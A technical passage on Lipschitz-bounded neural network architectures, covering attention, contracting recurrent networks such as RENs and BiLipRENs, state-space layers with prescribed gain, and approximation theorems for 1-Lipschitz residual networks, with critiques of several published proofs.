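Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) and the weights for each i sum to 1.

Full attention first multiplies the tokens by trained matrices, which produce "queries" and "keys" for the inner products and "values" for the average.

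This map has no global Lipschitz constant. Consider three one-dimensional tokens, 0, a and −a. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If it moves slightly in the positive direction, weight shifts from −a to a, and the output changes at the rate

(2a² + 1)/3.

For a = 10 the rate is 67, and for a = 100 it is 6,667. With a = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output from 0 to about 5.8. A token's position has more influence on the weights when the other tokens are larger, and the weights multiply those same large tokens. If all tokens stay within a fixed distance of the origin, the rate has a finite bound, but this bound grows with the square of that distance.

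Brau and colleagues describe several repairs. One replaces the inner product with the negative squared distance between query and key, so a token gives little weight to tokens far from it, though the resulting bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Their version uses separate matrices for queries and keys, but a global bound requires at least that both use the same matrix. Suppose the tokens are one-dimensional, each query equals its token and each key is twice its token. Take the tokens c, (c + a)/2 and (c − a)/2, with c much larger than a. The first token's query is equally far from the keys of the other two and very far from its own key. Its output then changes at a rate of about a² with respect to that token, which again has no limit. A shared matrix prevents this because a token's own key is always the nearest to its query.

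LipsFormer replaces the inner product of query and key with the cosine of the angle between them, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and gives the correction in each residual connection a small weight. According to Brau and colleagues, such designs have so far been used to stabilise training. As of October 2026, they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

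The differential-equation approach carries over easily to the feed-forward half of a transformer block, which processes each token separately. If the same 1-Lipschitz map acts on every token, the distance between two lists of tokens cannot grow, so a convex potential layer can be used without changes, as in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*.

For attention itself, a gradient step exists when the tokens that a token x attends to are fixed. Call their keys k₁, …, kₙ and consider the function

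f(x) = log Σⱼ exp(⟨kⱼ, x⟩).

It is convex, and its gradient is Σⱼ pⱼkⱼ with pⱼ proportional to exp(⟨kⱼ, x⟩), which is attention with the keys also serving as values. The matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of the keys under the weights pⱼ. If no key is longer than R, its largest eigenvalue is at most R², and

x − h·Σⱼ pⱼkⱼ

is non-expansive in x for every h up to 2/R². As in the convex potential layer, the guarantee requires a minus sign and the same vectors in both roles. Ordinary attention with a skip connection adds the average instead.

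The argument covers a model that looks up information in a fixed memory. In self-attention, the keys come from the same input as x, so perturbing that input changes both x and the potential it descends. A bound for the whole sequence must also control the change in the potential.

A network can also mix information between positions without attention. LipNeXt, an image classifier that Brau and colleagues describe, multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts pixels by a fixed pattern, and multiplies by the transposed matrix. All three operations preserve distances exactly. Information travels farther with each layer, as it does through a stack of small convolutions. However, the mixing pattern does not depend on the input as it does in attention, where that dependence makes the operation both useful and hard to bound.

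## Building recurrent layers with a bound over time

A recurrent layer reads a sequence, such as a sound recording or a series of sensor readings, one element at a time. It keeps a vector x, called the state, as its memory and applies the same function at every step:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), yₜ = h(xₜ, uₜ),

where uₜ is the new input and yₜ the output. A bound for such a layer must hold for sequences of any length. It must also allow for perturbations that enter at every step while the effects of earlier ones are still in the state.

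For this reason, a non-expansive step is not enough. The layer xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ keeps the distance between two states constant when both receive the same inputs. But if every input increases by 0.01, the state after 1,000 steps increases by 10.

### Forgetting the start and limiting the response

A recurrent layer is contracting if two runs with the same inputs but different starting states approach each other at a fixed rate:

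‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ K·ρᵗ·‖x₀ − x′₀‖, with ρ < 1.

The constant K, called the overshoot, allows for some growth at the start. An input–output Lipschitz bound compares two runs that start in the same state and receive different inputs. For every length of sequence, it requires

Σ‖yₜ − y′ₜ‖² ≤ γ²·Σ‖uₜ − u′ₜ‖².

The number γ is the gain. Neither property implies the other. In the layer xₜ₊₁ = uₜ³, with the state as its output, the starting state has no effect after one step, but the layer has no finite gain because the slope of the cube is unbounded. The layer xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ with output yₜ = uₜ has gain 1, but differences in its hidden state double at every step.

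One can obtain both properties by bounding a single step. Suppose that

‖f(x, u) − f(x′, u′)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − x′‖ + b‖u − u′‖, with ρ < 1.

Write eₜ for the distance between the two states at step t and dₜ for the distance between the inputs. Then eₜ₊₁ ≤ ρeₜ + bdₜ, and applying this repeatedly gives

eₜ ≤ ρᵗe₀ + b·(dₜ₋₁ + ρdₜ₋₂ + … + ρᵗ⁻¹d₀).

With equal inputs, only the first term remains, so the layer is contracting. With equal starting states and input changes of at most d, summing the geometric series gives eₜ ≤ bd/(1 − ρ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, b/(1 − ρ) also bounds the gain from inputs to states when both are measured by the square root of their sum of squares over time. For b = 1, this factor is 10 at ρ = 0.9 and 100 at ρ = 0.99. The linear layer xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + buₜ approaches the bound on eₜ when all inputs shift by d, so the bound cannot be tightened without more information about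 f.

A classifier that uses only the last state has a smaller constant. If the perturbation of the whole sequence has Euclidean length ε, the last state moves by at most bε/√(1 − ρ²). For b = 1, the factor multiplying ε is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1, it becomes √T for a sequence of T steps, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image read one pixel at a time. A layer that is only non-expansive (ρ = 1) can therefore support a certificate for sequences of a fixed length, but the certificate weakens as the length grows.

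The convex potential layer gives a simple recurrent design of this kind:

xₜ₊₁ = ρ·(xₜ − hWᵀσ(Wxₜ + Uuₜ + c)), with h ≤ 2/‖W‖₂².

For any fixed input, the expression in brackets is a convex potential layer with a shifted offset, so the whole step contracts at rate ρ. The step's input gain b is at most ρh‖W‖₂‖U‖₂. Most published recurrent designs start from other dynamics, and their guarantees vary widely in strength.

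### The antisymmetric recurrent network

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AntisymmetricRNN*, adapted Haber and Ruthotto's antisymmetric layer to sequences. They wanted gradients to pass through many time steps without exploding or vanishing. Their update is an explicit Euler step of size ε:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ε·tanh((W − Wᵀ − γI)xₜ₋₁ + Vuₜ + c).

Here γ is a small damping constant, not the gain. Chang and colleagues use the same eigenvalue argument as Haber and Ruthotto, which requires the Jacobian to change slowly. They justify that assumption by the fact that the slopes of tanh lie between 0 and 1. This range limits how much the Jacobian can change but not how quickly, since a new input can take a unit from slope 1 to a slope near 0 in a single step.

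*Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for two units without input, the undamped equation keeps the closed orbits of the original layer. Varying inputs destroy this structure.

The two-unit network that Chang and colleagues use as a demonstration has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all input sequences and lengths. It uses ε = 0.1, γ = 0.15 and the skew-symmetric matrix [[0, −2], [2, 0]]. Near the origin, one step still multiplies distances by 1.005, because cancelling the expansion of the Euler step would take a γ of about 0.202. If the inputs hold the first unit at slope 1 and saturate the second for 15 steps, then reverse the roles for another 15, the product of the 30 Jacobians has an eigenvalue of about −5.6. When this pattern repeats, some small differences grow 5.6-fold every 30 steps, or about 30-million-fold in 300 steps.

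Chang and colleagues also propose a gated version, in which a factor between 0 and 1 scales each unit's update. They argue that its Jacobian is still a diagonal matrix times a skew-symmetric one, so its eigenvalues stay close to the imaginary axis. That conclusion requires the diagonal entries to have the same sign, but each entry combines the slope of the gate with the value of tanh, which can be negative. Entries of 1 and −0.24 are possible, and with the matrix above they give real eigenvalues of about ±1, so the gated version can fail even the eigenvalue criterion.

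*Constructing Gradient Controllable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2019) reports that learning is extremely sensitive to ε and γ, and that choosing them required a dense grid search because no rule for doing so was known.

### The Lipschitz recurrent network

Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a linear term to the dynamics:

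dx/dt = Ax + tanh(Wx + Uu + c).

They build both A and W from freely trained matrices M by the formula

(1 − β)(M + Mᵀ) + β(M − Mᵀ) − γI.

The constant β sets the balance between the symmetric and skew-symmetric parts, and γ again adds damping. The eigenvalues of the symmetric part of this matrix are 2(1 − β)λ − γ, for each eigenvalue λ of the symmetric part of M. The proposition in the paper omits the factor 2, so a designer who relies on it may choose a γ that is too small.

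Their theorem states that the network converges exponentially to an equilibrium, if it has one, under either of two conditions. The norm condition requires every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A to lie below −‖W‖₂. The sign condition requires the symmetric parts of A and W to be negative definite and AᵀW + WᵀA to be positive definite. Both also require W to be invertible.

An equilibrium is of little use when the input keeps changing, because the resting point moves with it. The norm condition, however, guarantees more than the theorem states. Let −a be the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, and let v be the difference between two solutions. Since tanh is 1-Lipschitz,

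d/dt ‖v‖ ≤ −(a − ‖W‖₂)·‖v‖ + ‖U‖₂·‖u − u′‖.

The equation therefore contracts for every input signal, and its gain from input to state is at most ‖U‖₂/(a − ‖W‖₂). With a = 1, ‖W‖₂ = 0.9 and ‖U‖₂ = 1, this bound is 10. A recurrent network that discretizes the equation with explicit Euler steps also contracts if the steps are short enough.

The sign condition gives no such guarantee. The matrices A = W = [[−0.01, −1], [1, −0.01]] satisfy it, but inputs that alternately saturate the two units, switching at each quarter-turn of the difference vector, multiply that vector's length by about 1.93 every half-turn. The error in the published proof is to test a complex matrix for positivity using only real vectors, which is valid only if W is symmetric. Erichson and colleagues state that the input may vary arbitrarily, which is true under the norm condition but not the sign condition.

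This matters because their training plots track the sign condition. They also acknowledge that nothing keeps the weights inside the stable region, although a β close to 1 makes the weights drift out more slowly. The experiments therefore show how well the architecture learns but do not establish a bound for the trained networks. In the main test, a network receives a handwritten MNIST digit one pixel at a time, over 784 steps, and then classifies it. A harder version presents the pixels in a fixed shuffled order. The LSTM in the table is a widely used gated recurrent network.

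| Network | Size of state | Weights | Ordered pixels | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 128 | about 68,000 | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Antisymmetric | 128 | about 10,000 | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Lipschitz, small | 64 | about 9,000 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Lipschitz, large | 128 | about 34,000 | 99.4% | 96.3% |

These results date from 2020, and Erichson and colleagues took the scores of the other networks from earlier papers. On a speech prediction task, their network had a squared error of 2.82 on test data, compared with 5.48 for the best competitor of similar size. They also attacked networks that read the digits in 98 steps of eight pixels. Under one standard attack, the Lipschitz network kept an accuracy of 93.0% and the antisymmetric network 84.7%. Under the most damaging attack, their accuracies were 54.1% and 44.3%. The attacks used only seven iterations, and stronger ones could lower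 all these accuracies.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester developed the recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, whose guarantee holds for every setting of the trainable numbers. It connects a linear system to a layer of activation functions in a loop:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂uₜ,
vₜ = C₁xₜ + D₁₁wₜ + D₁₂uₜ,
yₜ = C₂xₜ + D₂₁wₜ + D₂₂uₜ,
wₜ = σ(vₜ).

Each linear equation also has an offset, omitted here. The vector wₜ depends on vₜ, which depends on wₜ through D₁₁. The network must therefore solve an equation for wₜ at each step, and this part of the network is the equilibrium layer. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, the network can compute its units in order, each from those before it. An ordinary deep feedforward network is a special case of this arrangement.

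For a general D₁₁, the equation may have several solutions or none. With one ReLU unit it reads w = max(0, dw + c). For d = 2 and c = −1, both w = 0 and w = 1 solve it, while for d = 2 and c = 1 nothing does. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, recall a sufficient condition for exactly one solution: some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

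2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ

positive definite. For one unit this reduces to d < 1, so a strongly negative d is harmless.

Uniqueness follows from the slope inequality behind the rescaled convex potential layer. If w and w′ both solve the equation, let Δw be their difference and Δv = D₁₁Δw the difference between the inputs to σ. Each unit satisfies Δwᵢ² ≤ Δwᵢ·Δvᵢ. Weighting these inequalities by 2Λᵢᵢ and adding them gives

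⟨Δw, (2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ)Δw⟩ ≤ 0,

which is possible only if Δw = 0.

To prove contraction, one measures the difference Δx between two states by V(Δx) = ⟨Δx, PΔx⟩, where P is a positive definite matrix. Let Δx⁺ be the difference after one step with equal inputs. The condition is

V(Δx) − V(Δx⁺) + 2⟨Δw, Λ(Δw − Δv)⟩ > 0

for every choice of Δx and Δw that are not both zero, with Δx⁺ = AΔx + B₁Δw and Δv = C₁Δx + D₁₁Δw. By the slope inequality, the last term is never positive in the actual network. So V(Δx⁺) must be smaller than V(Δx), and because the inequality is strict, V shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. Written out, the condition says that the matrix

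[[P − AᵀPA, −C₁ᵀΛ − AᵀPB₁], [−ΛC₁ − B₁ᵀPA, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ − B₁ᵀPB₁]]

is positive definite. Its lower right block can be positive definite only if the equilibrium condition holds, so the one inequality covers both.

To prescribe a gain γ as well, one lets the inputs differ by Δu and the outputs by Δy, and requires

V(Δx) − V(Δx⁺) + 2⟨Δw, Λ(Δw − Δv)⟩ + γ‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖²/γ > 0.

The slope term can again be dropped. Adding the inequalities for all steps cancels the intermediate values of V, leaving

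Σ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ²·Σ‖Δu‖² + γ·V(Δx₀).

If both runs start in the same state, this is the input–output Lipschitz bound.

The method's bound is exact for the leaky average xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + (1 − ρ)uₜ with output yₜ = xₜ, whose gain is 1 by the formula b/(1 − ρ). With γ = 1, P = 1/(1 − ρ) and no activation functions, the left side of the condition becomes ρ·(Δx − Δu)². This is never negative, so the same argument gives a bound of 1. The strict inequality holds for every γ above 1.

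Because P can weight directions differently, a REN doesn't have to shrink the Euclidean distance between states at every step. Zhang and colleagues computed a rate of 0.9 and an overshoot of about 3.03 for one of their trained networks, so the distance between two of its states may triple before it shrinks.

Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, show why a control engineer may need both contraction and a limit on gain. They add a contracting REN to a conventional controller for a quadrotor. The REN receives the difference between the measured state and the state predicted by a model of the aircraft. If the model is exact, this difference is only the outside disturbance, which the REN cannot influence, so contraction is enough to keep the combined system stable. If the model is wrong, the difference also depends on the REN's own commands.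 This creates a feedback loop, so ruling out instability also requires a limit on the REN's gain.

### Training without constraints and removing the equilibrium layer

Unconstrained gradient descent on the weights would soon violate a matrix inequality. The REN avoids this with a direct parametrisation, a formula that turns any list of numbers into weights that satisfy the inequality. Training adjusts the list by ordinary gradient descent, with no constraint or correction.

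The formula is easiest to follow in a simplified successor, *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025), which sets D₁₁ to zero, removing the equilibrium layer, and replaces the activation function with a whole 1-Lipschitz network φ. Contraction follows from a small-gain argument. If the linear part has a gain below 1 from w to v, and φ has a gain of at most 1 from v back to w, any difference passing around the loop must decay to zero.

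For contraction, the free quantities are the matrices X, Y, C₁ and B, and a small constant ε > 0. One forms

H = XᵀX + εI + [[C₁ᵀC₁, 0], [0, BBᵀ]],

divides it into four square blocks, and sets

E = (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + Y − Yᵀ)/2, A = E⁻¹H₂₁, B₁ = E⁻¹B.

The matrix E always has an inverse because its symmetric part is positive definite. In one dimension, let all four entries of XᵀX be s², and write q for C₁ and p for B. Then

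A = s²/E and B₁ = p/E, with E = s² + (p² + q²)/2 + ε.

The slope of a step in x is at most A + |B₁q| = (s² + |pq|)/E. Since |pq| ≤ (p² + q²)/2, this bound is always below 1. This guarantees contraction but not a particular rate. As s grows, A approaches 1, so training can produce a very slow decay. The input matrix B₂ is also unrestricted, and the network's gain, though finite, may be large.

The small-gain condition uses less information than the REN does, because it treats φ only as 1-Lipschitz and ignores the sign of its slopes. Consider the step 0.5x − 1.4·max(0, x). Its slopes are 0.5 and −0.9, so it contracts. But with A = 0.5 and the ReLU as φ, the small-gain test fails, since 0.5 + 1.4 is more than 1. The same step equals

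−0.2x + 0.7·(x − 2·max(0, x)).

The expression in brackets is a convex potential layer, and the test now succeeds because 0.2 + 0.7 is less than 1. Barbara and colleagues note that, in general, training the linear part and φ together removes much of the apparent restriction.

On a modern graphics processor, one step of a model of aircraft vibrations took 283 microseconds with the REN and 12.6 with an R2DN that had a similar number of weights. Across five tasks, R2DN was 14.5 to 45.7 times faster. The RENs were slower even with the triangular form of D₁₁, because solving for one unit after another makes poor use of a processor built for parallel work. R2DN was slightly less accurate on the vibration task and when classifying small photographs pixel by pixel, but more accurate at estimating the hidden state of a physical process. All the networks in the comparison were contracting but had no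 prescribed gain, so the loss in performance from a tight input–output bound remains unmeasured.

When the gain is prescribed, Barbara and colleagues also set D₂₂ to zero, which removes the direct linear path from input to output. They warn that this may limit what the network can represent when the bound is tight, although φ can still provide a direct path.

### State-space models with a prescribed gain

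A state-space sequence model uses linear recurrent layers,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, yₜ = Cxₜ + Duₜ,

and places nonlinear layers between them. Linear recurrences are attractive because a processor can evaluate many time steps in parallel. The gain of such a layer is the largest factor by which it amplifies a steady oscillation of any frequency.

One way to fix the gain at 1 is the dynamic orthogonal layer that Zhang and colleagues use. They require the combined matrix [[A, B], [C, D]] to be orthogonal, and obtain it from free parameters by a Cayley transform. Since an orthogonal matrix preserves length,

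‖Δxₜ₊₁‖² + ‖Δyₜ‖² = ‖Δxₜ‖² + ‖Δuₜ‖².

When the starting states are equal, summing this over all steps shows that the total squared change in the outputs never exceeds that in the inputs, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz for sequences of any length. Inserting a convex potential layer that acts on each yₜ separately keeps the whole stack 1-Lipschitz.

With a single state, for example, one can take A = ρ, B = C = √(1 − ρ²) and D = −ρ. For ρ = 0.99, an input of 1 produces an immediate output of −0.99, followed by 0.0199, 0.0197 and so on. The squares of these outputs add to 1, but only 2% of that total arrives after the first step. A larger state can delay much more of the signal.

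Barbara and colleagues point to two other designs with prescribed bounds, by Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) and by Zakwan and colleagues (2026), and note that neither has yet been tested at scale. These bounds do not carry over to language models such as Mamba, whose matrices depend on the input. If A depends on uₜ, changing the input changes the matrix that multiplies the state, so the effect of the change grows with the size of the state, which is similar to the difficulty with attention.

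### Bounding the inverse as well

A small gain also permits a network that ignores its input. To exclude this, Zhang and colleagues require a lower bound too:

μ‖Δu‖ ≤ ‖Δy‖ ≤ ν‖Δu‖,

where the norms now run over the whole sequence. They call their network the BiLipREN. Its basic block satisfies

(μ + ν)·⟨Δy, Δu⟩ ≥ μν‖Δu‖² + ‖Δy‖².

Since ⟨Δy, Δu⟩ is at most ‖Δy‖·‖Δu‖, rearranging gives

(‖Δy‖ − μ‖Δu‖)·(ν‖Δu‖ − ‖Δy‖) ≥ 0.

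The two factors cannot both be negative when μ ≤ ν, so ‖Δy‖ lies between the two limits. A matrix inequality like the earlier one enforces this condition, and the REN's parametrisation satisfies the inequality automatically. Stacking these blocks with orthogonal layers gives more flexible networks, whose bounds are the products of the individual bounds.

The same inequality makes D₂₂ invertible, so one can solve the output equation for uₜ and substitute the result into the other equations. This produces another contracting REN, which reconstructs the inputs from the outputs. In an extended version, Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2026) bound the reconstruction error by 1/μ times the error in the outputs, plus a fixed multiple of the error in the starting state. With μ = 0.1, noise in the outputs can grow tenfold. They note that the inverse generally needs an iterative solver at each step, even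 when the original network can compute its units in order.

The 2025 experiment used four carts connected by nonlinear springs and dampers. The network had to predict the position of the last cart from the force applied to the first. A BiLipREN with μ = 0.1 and ν = 5 fitted both the training and test data slightly worse than a contracting REN of the same size. However, inverting the BiLipREN recovered the force from noisy positions, and a contracting REN is not guaranteed to have an inverse.

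The lower bound applies to the whole output sequence and does not lengthen the network's memory. Each input affects the output mainly through D₂₂, in the same step, and its effect on the state can still fade soon afterwards.

### The cost in memory

If each step multiplies Euclidean distances between states by at most ρ < 1, an input's influence on the state decays at least as fast as ρᵗ. After 100 steps, at most 0.003% of it remains at ρ = 0.9 and at most 37% at ρ = 0.99. After the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, at most 0.04% of the first pixel's influence remains at ρ = 0.99. Backpropagated gradients shrink at least as fast, so training receives almost no signal about distant inputs.

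A contracting network also behaves much like a feedforward network with a limited window of recent inputs, because earlier inputs can contribute very little. If the network is restarted from the wrong state and reads only the most recent inputs, the resulting error falls to 1% of its initial size after 44 steps at ρ = 0.9, and after 459 steps at ρ = 0.99.

Erichson and colleagues cite Miller and Hardt's *Stable Recurrent Models* (2019) for the view that stable networks have well-behaved gradients over time. They object that a stable network can still forget too quickly, so they choose dynamics that decay slowly or not at all. In their experiments, the best values of β were 0.65 to 0.70 for ordered pixels and 0.80 to 0.85 for shuffled ones. A purely skew-symmetric matrix, with β = 1, did worse in both cases, so some controlled growth and decay helped.

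A recurrent layer can also retain an input by using a larger state. A chain of n cells, each passing its content to the next, holds an input at full strength for n steps and then discards it. The chain has a gain of 1 and is contracting in the sense that allows an overshoot, but for n = 100 and a rate of 0.9, the overshoot K must be at least about 34,000. Its individual steps do not shrink all Euclidean distances, so a design that shrinks them at every step cannot represent it, but a REN with a suitable P can. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a dynamic orthogonal layer with 30 states to reproduce a one-second delay, while a BiLipREN modelled the rest of the system.

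A contracting network cannot retain information indefinitely. For example, to output whether a binary sequence has contained an odd number of ones so far, a network must keep the states for odd and even counts apart, but contraction makes them converge when later inputs are identical. A network with a finite input–output gain cannot do this task either, because changing one early bit changes every later output, and the total change grows without limit.

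For sequences of known length T, a designer can choose ρ = 1 − 1/T and retain up to about 37% of the first input's influence at the end. With T = 784 and b = 1, the gain from all inputs to all states is at most 784, and the Lipschitz constant of the last state is at most about 20.

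## Which functions the constrained network can still represent

No 1-Lipschitz network can represent a function that changes faster than the bound allows. A given network may also fail to represent a function that satisfies the bound because its layers cannot compute it, in which case a better architecture would help.

### What the bound excludes

On a closed, bounded set of inputs, the loss due to the bound has an exact size. For a continuous function f with a single output and a Lipschitz constant K, let E be the largest value of

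|f(x) − f(y)| − K·‖x − y‖

over all pairs of inputs. At the worst pair, f changes by E more than any K-Lipschitz function can. The errors of such a function at the two points therefore add up to at least E, so one of them is at least E/2. The function

g(x) = E/2 + min over y of (f(y) + K·‖x − y‖)

is K-Lipschitz and achieves this error, because the minimum always lies between f(x) − E and f(x).

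For x² on the interval from −1 to 1 with K = 1, the worst pair of inputs is 1 and ½, and the best possible error is 1/8. Multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by 2 removes the error, since x²/2 is 1-Lipschitz on this interval, but a perturbation of length ε can then move the output by 2ε. No such factor removes the error for √x on the interval from 0 to 1, because its slope is infinite at 0. The best possible error there is 1/(8K) for K ≥ ½, so halving the error doubles the sensitivity to perturbations.

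For a classifier, such rescaling does not change the certified radius, and the bound need not reduce accuracy. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and let the score of class k at x be minus the distance from x to the nearest member of that class. Each score is 1-Lipschitz. At a member of class y, the score of y is 0 and all others are at most −2r. A perturbation of length ε changes each score by at most ε, so the prediction stays the same for every ε below r. If two inputs from different classes are exactly 2r apart, no classifier can guarantee a radius larger than r at both, because their midpoint can have only one label. However, computing these scores requires knowing every member of every class. With only the training examples, the method becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which may generalise poorly.

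### Linear maps

Meunier and colleagues doubted whether convex potential layers could represent even all linear 1-Lipschitz maps. With a quadratic potential, a safe explicit Euler step is multiplication by a symmetric matrix S with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. A layer can produce every such S, since S = I − 2·(I − S)/2 and the eigenvalues of (I − S)/2 lie between 0 and 1. A stack of these layers therefore computes a product of such matrices. In an appendix, Meunier and colleagues claim that some square matrix M with ‖M‖₂ ≤ 1 is not a product of any number of such matrices, and conclude that some linear 1-Lipschitz map cannot even be approximated.

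The claim is wrong, because every d × d matrix M with ‖M‖₂ ≤ 1 is a product of at most 2d + 1 allowed factors. M has a singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with the singular values as its entries. These entries lie between 0 and 1, so Σ is an allowed factor. U and Vᵀ are each a product of at most d reflections I − 2uuᵀ, where u is a unit vector. A reflection is symmetric with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it is allowed too.

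Three factors are in fact enough. Write M = (UΣUᵀ)(UVᵀ). The matrix UΣUᵀ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The matrix UVᵀ is orthogonal, so in a suitable basis it consists of rotations in separate planes and sign changes. Each rotation is a product of two reflections, and one symmetric matrix can perform a reflection in every plane at once. For example, a quarter-turn of the plane is

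[[0, −1], [1, 0]] = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] · [[1, 0], [0, −1]],

which flips the second coordinate and then swaps the two. Each step goes down a convex potential, yet together they rotate.

The version that Meunier and colleagues published at ICML in 2022 repeats the claim. Both versions cite an online discussion for the proof, and its title is about factorisation into two Hermitian matrices (symmetric matrices, in the real case). A limit on products of two such matrices would not extend to products of arbitrary length.

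With ReLU, the result holds on any bounded set of inputs. Large enough offsets keep all units active, so the layer computes (I − hWᵀW)x − hWᵀb, and an offset in the last layer can remove the accumulated constant. The network cannot represent rotations over the whole space. With b = 0, the layer sends x and −x to points that differ by 2x − hWᵀWx, which is shorter than 2x unless Wx = 0. Far from the origin, offsets do not change this. This limitation has no practical effect on images, because pixel values are bounded.

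### Approximating every scalar 1-Lipschitz function

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove what they describe as the first universal approximation theorems for 1-Lipschitz residual networks. Their first network class consists of functions

x ↦ vᵀΦ_L(…Φ₁(Qx + q)…).

The lifting matrix Q maps the input to a hidden vector of any size, and v is a unit vector. Each layer Φ maps z to z − τWᵀσ(Wz + b), where σ is ReLU, ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2. Width and depth are unlimited. Q is not constrained directly, but the class includes only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole. By the theorem, these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output to any accuracy on any closed, bounded set.

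The proof uses the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which requires a class of 1-Lipschitz functions to be a lattice and to separate points. A lattice contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. A class separates points if, for any two inputs x and y and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some member takes the value a at x and b at y.

To see why these properties suffice, take a target f and a tolerance ε. For each pair of points x and y, choose a member of the class that agrees with f at both. For a fixed x, each chosen function stays below f + ε in a neighbourhood of its y, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the set. The minimum of the corresponding functions is then below f + ε everywhere and equals f at x, so it stays above f − ε in a neighbourhood of x. As x varies, finitely many of these neighbourhoods of x also cover the set, so the maximum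 of the corresponding minima is within ε of f everywhere.

Separating points is easy, since an affine function that changes only in the direction x − y has slope |a − b|/‖x − y‖, which is at most 1. To form the maximum, Murari and colleagues run the two networks side by side, as blocks of one larger network. In the simplest case, their outputs f and g occupy two entries. A layer with W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2 then computes

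(f, g) ↦ (f + σ(g − f), g − σ(g − f)) = (max(f, g), min(f, g)).

For instance, both (3, 5) and (5, 3) become (5, 3). A single ReLU unit performs this fold along the line f = g when it takes the largest safe step.

A second proof builds the approximation explicitly. Every continuous piecewise affine function is a maximum of minima of affine functions:

f(x) = maxᵢ minⱼ (aᵢⱼᵀx + bᵢⱼ).

If f is 1-Lipschitz, the vectors aᵢⱼ have length at most 1. The lifting matrix computes all the affine functions at once, and the layers take the minima and then the maximum, so the network represents f exactly. For example, the tent function max(min(1 + x, 1 − x), 0) needs three hidden entries and two layers. Since piecewise affine 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, this construction gives another proof of the theorem.

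The theorem's main practical weakness is that the lifting matrix Q is unconstrained. For the tent function, Q has spectral norm √2, so the product rule gives a bound of √2 when the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The norm can reach √n with n affine pieces, so with 1,000 pieces the certified radius could be about 32 times too small. Murari and colleagues suggest leaving Q free during training and penalising gradients with norm above 1 at sampled inputs, but this does not bound the gradient elsewhere. Published networks instead limit the norm of Q to 1, and it does not follow from the theorem that this smaller class is universal.

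### Fixed width and explicit constraints

The second theorem removes both the free lifting matrix and the unlimited width. For inputs with d entries, a width of d + 3 is enough. The hidden state consists of three single numbers and one block of d entries. Each residual layer replaces the first two numbers with their maximum and minimum, leaves the third unchanged, and applies an ordinary gradient step to the block. Between these layers, Murari and colleagues insert affine maps with matrices divided into the same four parts, such that

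Σⱼ ‖Aᵢⱼ‖₂ ≤ 1 for every row of blocks i.

Each of the four blocks of the lifting matrix has norm at most 1, and the absolute values of the entries of the output vector v sum to at most 1.

The Lipschitz guarantee holds because every part of the hidden state, taken by itself, is a 1-Lipschitz function of the original input. The lifting matrix establishes this property, and each later operation preserves it. If all parts move by at most ‖x − y‖ before an affine map, then part i of the next state moves by at most Σⱼ ‖Aᵢⱼ‖₂·‖x − y‖, which is no more than ‖x − y‖. Maxima, minima and safe gradient steps also preserve the property, and the output vector combines the parts without exceeding the bound. Multiplying spectral norms over many layers would give a useless bound, because the affine maps can increase distances. For example, a map that keeps the block x and writes aᵀx into another entry, with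 a of length 1, multiplies some distances by √2.

The network can now compute a maximum of minima one piece at a time. The block keeps a copy of the input and three other numbers. The first is the minimum found so far, the second is the next piece, which an affine map computes from the stored input, and the third is the running maximum. Once a minimum is complete, the network compares it with the running maximum. This construction uses depth instead of width, so the depth grows with the number of pieces.

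The construction sets the d-entry block's learned correction to zero in every layer, so the theorem relies only on folding and the affine maps. More general gradient steps may make the network more efficient, but the proof doesn't show that they do. Murari and colleagues also leave open whether a fixed-width network without the affine maps would still be universal.

### From one score to several

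The critic in a Wasserstein GAN, which estimates the distance between real and generated data, needs only one output, but a classifier needs one score per class. Murari and colleagues extend their first theorem to 1-Lipschitz functions with c outputs, using an output matrix whose rows have length at most 1. However, the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves. Even if every output is 1-Lipschitz, the vector of outputs can have a Lipschitz constant as large as √c, for example when all outputs are equal.

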